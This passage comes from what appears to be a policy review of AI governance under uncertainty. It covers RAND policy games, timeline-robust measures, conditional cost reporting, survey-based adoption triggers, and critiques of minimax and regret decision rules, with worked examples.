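Sarma and colleagues also warn that rules introduced too early can burden start-ups more than large companies, discourage open-source work and hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs can also justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

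The argument is much stronger for some measures than for others. Hiring evaluators a decade too soon wastes a few salaries, whereas withholding a useful model for a decade means losing whatever people would have done with it. The review therefore prioritizes measures that are useful on any timeline and recommends that governments state which of their other policies depend on a particular timeline.

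In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to national security. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning or slowing the AI race. Their measures include making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons. Even this strategy is not neutral between futures, because a rival may see such countermeasures as preparation for an attack.

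### What policy games can show

Computer models are bad at predicting what officials will do in a crisis, so RAND runs games in which people act out the decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society faced either an economic crisis or a scenario about businesses and civil society. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

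Games like these are good for exposing gaps in a plan. If team after team looks for a quick way to support displaced workers and can't find one, the government learns about that gap without needing a forecast. The players' agreement also deserves some weight because they came from different sectors.

The games can't show how likely an economic crisis is, since the organisers chose the scenarios. Players given an economic crisis will worry about the economy, so the 26 games are not 26 independent pieces of evidence that one is coming. The games also can't show which policy would work best. To test that, the organisers would have to assign different pathways to teams at random and give every team the same events. Even then, the consequences of each move would depend on the judgement of whoever ran the game.

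Games can also reveal which belief a decision depends on. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier RAND series of games. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting edge favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing normal government procedures. An analyst who sees this knows to investigate next how large the advantage of being first is.

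### Reporting results without a stable baseline

An analyst without a stable baseline can still report costs if each figure comes with its conditions. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, compared with 2 percent without AI. A pathway that postponed AI's contribution by a year would therefore lower GDP at that point by about 0.4 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second. Because the average, about 6 percent, describes neither scenario, a legislator is better off with both figures and a list of what would have to be true for each.

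Manski has long argued for reporting ranges of this kind. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) restates his law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In his approach, researchers first report what the data show under weak assumptions, then show how much each stronger assumption narrows the range. Many economists dislike this because the ranges can be very wide, but a wide range still shows how much of a precise estimate comes from the assumptions.

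For risks, a relative change, such as the 48.5 percent cut in hazard in Gan's model, is usually more reliable than an absolute level. The analyst should report such a figure together with the assumptions about how long takeoff lasts and how productive safety research is.

Adoption rates are most useful when the government observes them rather than forecasting them. It can decide in advance what it will do once 40 percent of firms use AI. It has to specify the measure, since the share of firms that use AI and the share of work done with AI can differ severalfold. It also has to allow for firms that don't respond to surveys. If 70 percent of firms respond and 30 percent of those use AI, the true share could be anywhere from 21 percent, if none of the other firms use it, to 51 percent, if all of them do.

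A trigger set at 20 percent has then certainly been met, but nobody can tell whether one set at 40 percent has. Surveying ten times as many firms would not help if the same proportion didn't respond. The statistical office would have to persuade more firms to respond or find out how those that don't respond differ from the rest.

### The case against robustness methods

Critics argue that these methods favour caution, or even doing nothing. Minimax rules focus on the worst outcome, which Anderson and Zachary describe as an extreme form of risk aversion. A planner who always wants to keep options open can also postpone a decision indefinitely and justify the delay as robust. But delay is also harmful, because people go without a useful model while existing models remain dangerous.

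The criticism applies more to maximin than to regret, which counts missed benefits as well as losses. In the original table, holding ranks below staged release on regret because it would give up 10 points if progress were slow. Robustness methods also do not always lead to restrictions, as the finding in favour of vertical automation shows. They favour caution mainly when the analyst includes an extreme danger and leaves out an equally extreme benefit.

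A harder objection to answer is that choosing the scenarios brings probabilities back in. Suppose the table gains a column for very fast progress, in which immediate release loses 60 points, staged release 30 and holding 12. The maximum regret of staged release rises to 18, while that of holding stays at 10, so the government should now hold, even if the chance of very fast progress is one in a million. Without either fast column, immediate release has the lowest maximum regret. An analyst who decides which futures are plausible enough to include is therefore judging their probability, even without writing down a number.

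Adding more scenarios does not solve this. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses a single quantity, such as the length of a waiting period, at most two scenarios determine the result, however many the analyst has prepared. They conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may be replacing them with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Switching has a different weakness in that it works only if there is time to switch. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines, most of the preparations they recommend would come too late. If a restriction takes six months to prepare and the danger may arrive in four, the government has to decide now whether to start preparing, rather than wait for a trigger.

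The dispute over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios therefore returns in a milder form. Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise in which planners state only what they can agree on, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than a related core one. Suppose the government's advisers agree only that very fast progress is at most a third as likely as fast progress. The analyst then looks for the probabilities within this limit that give each pathway its highest average regret. For staged release, the highest average regret is 9, when fast progress has a probability of 75 percent and very fast progress 25 percent. For holding, it is still 10, when slow progress is certain, so staged release is again the better choice by one point.
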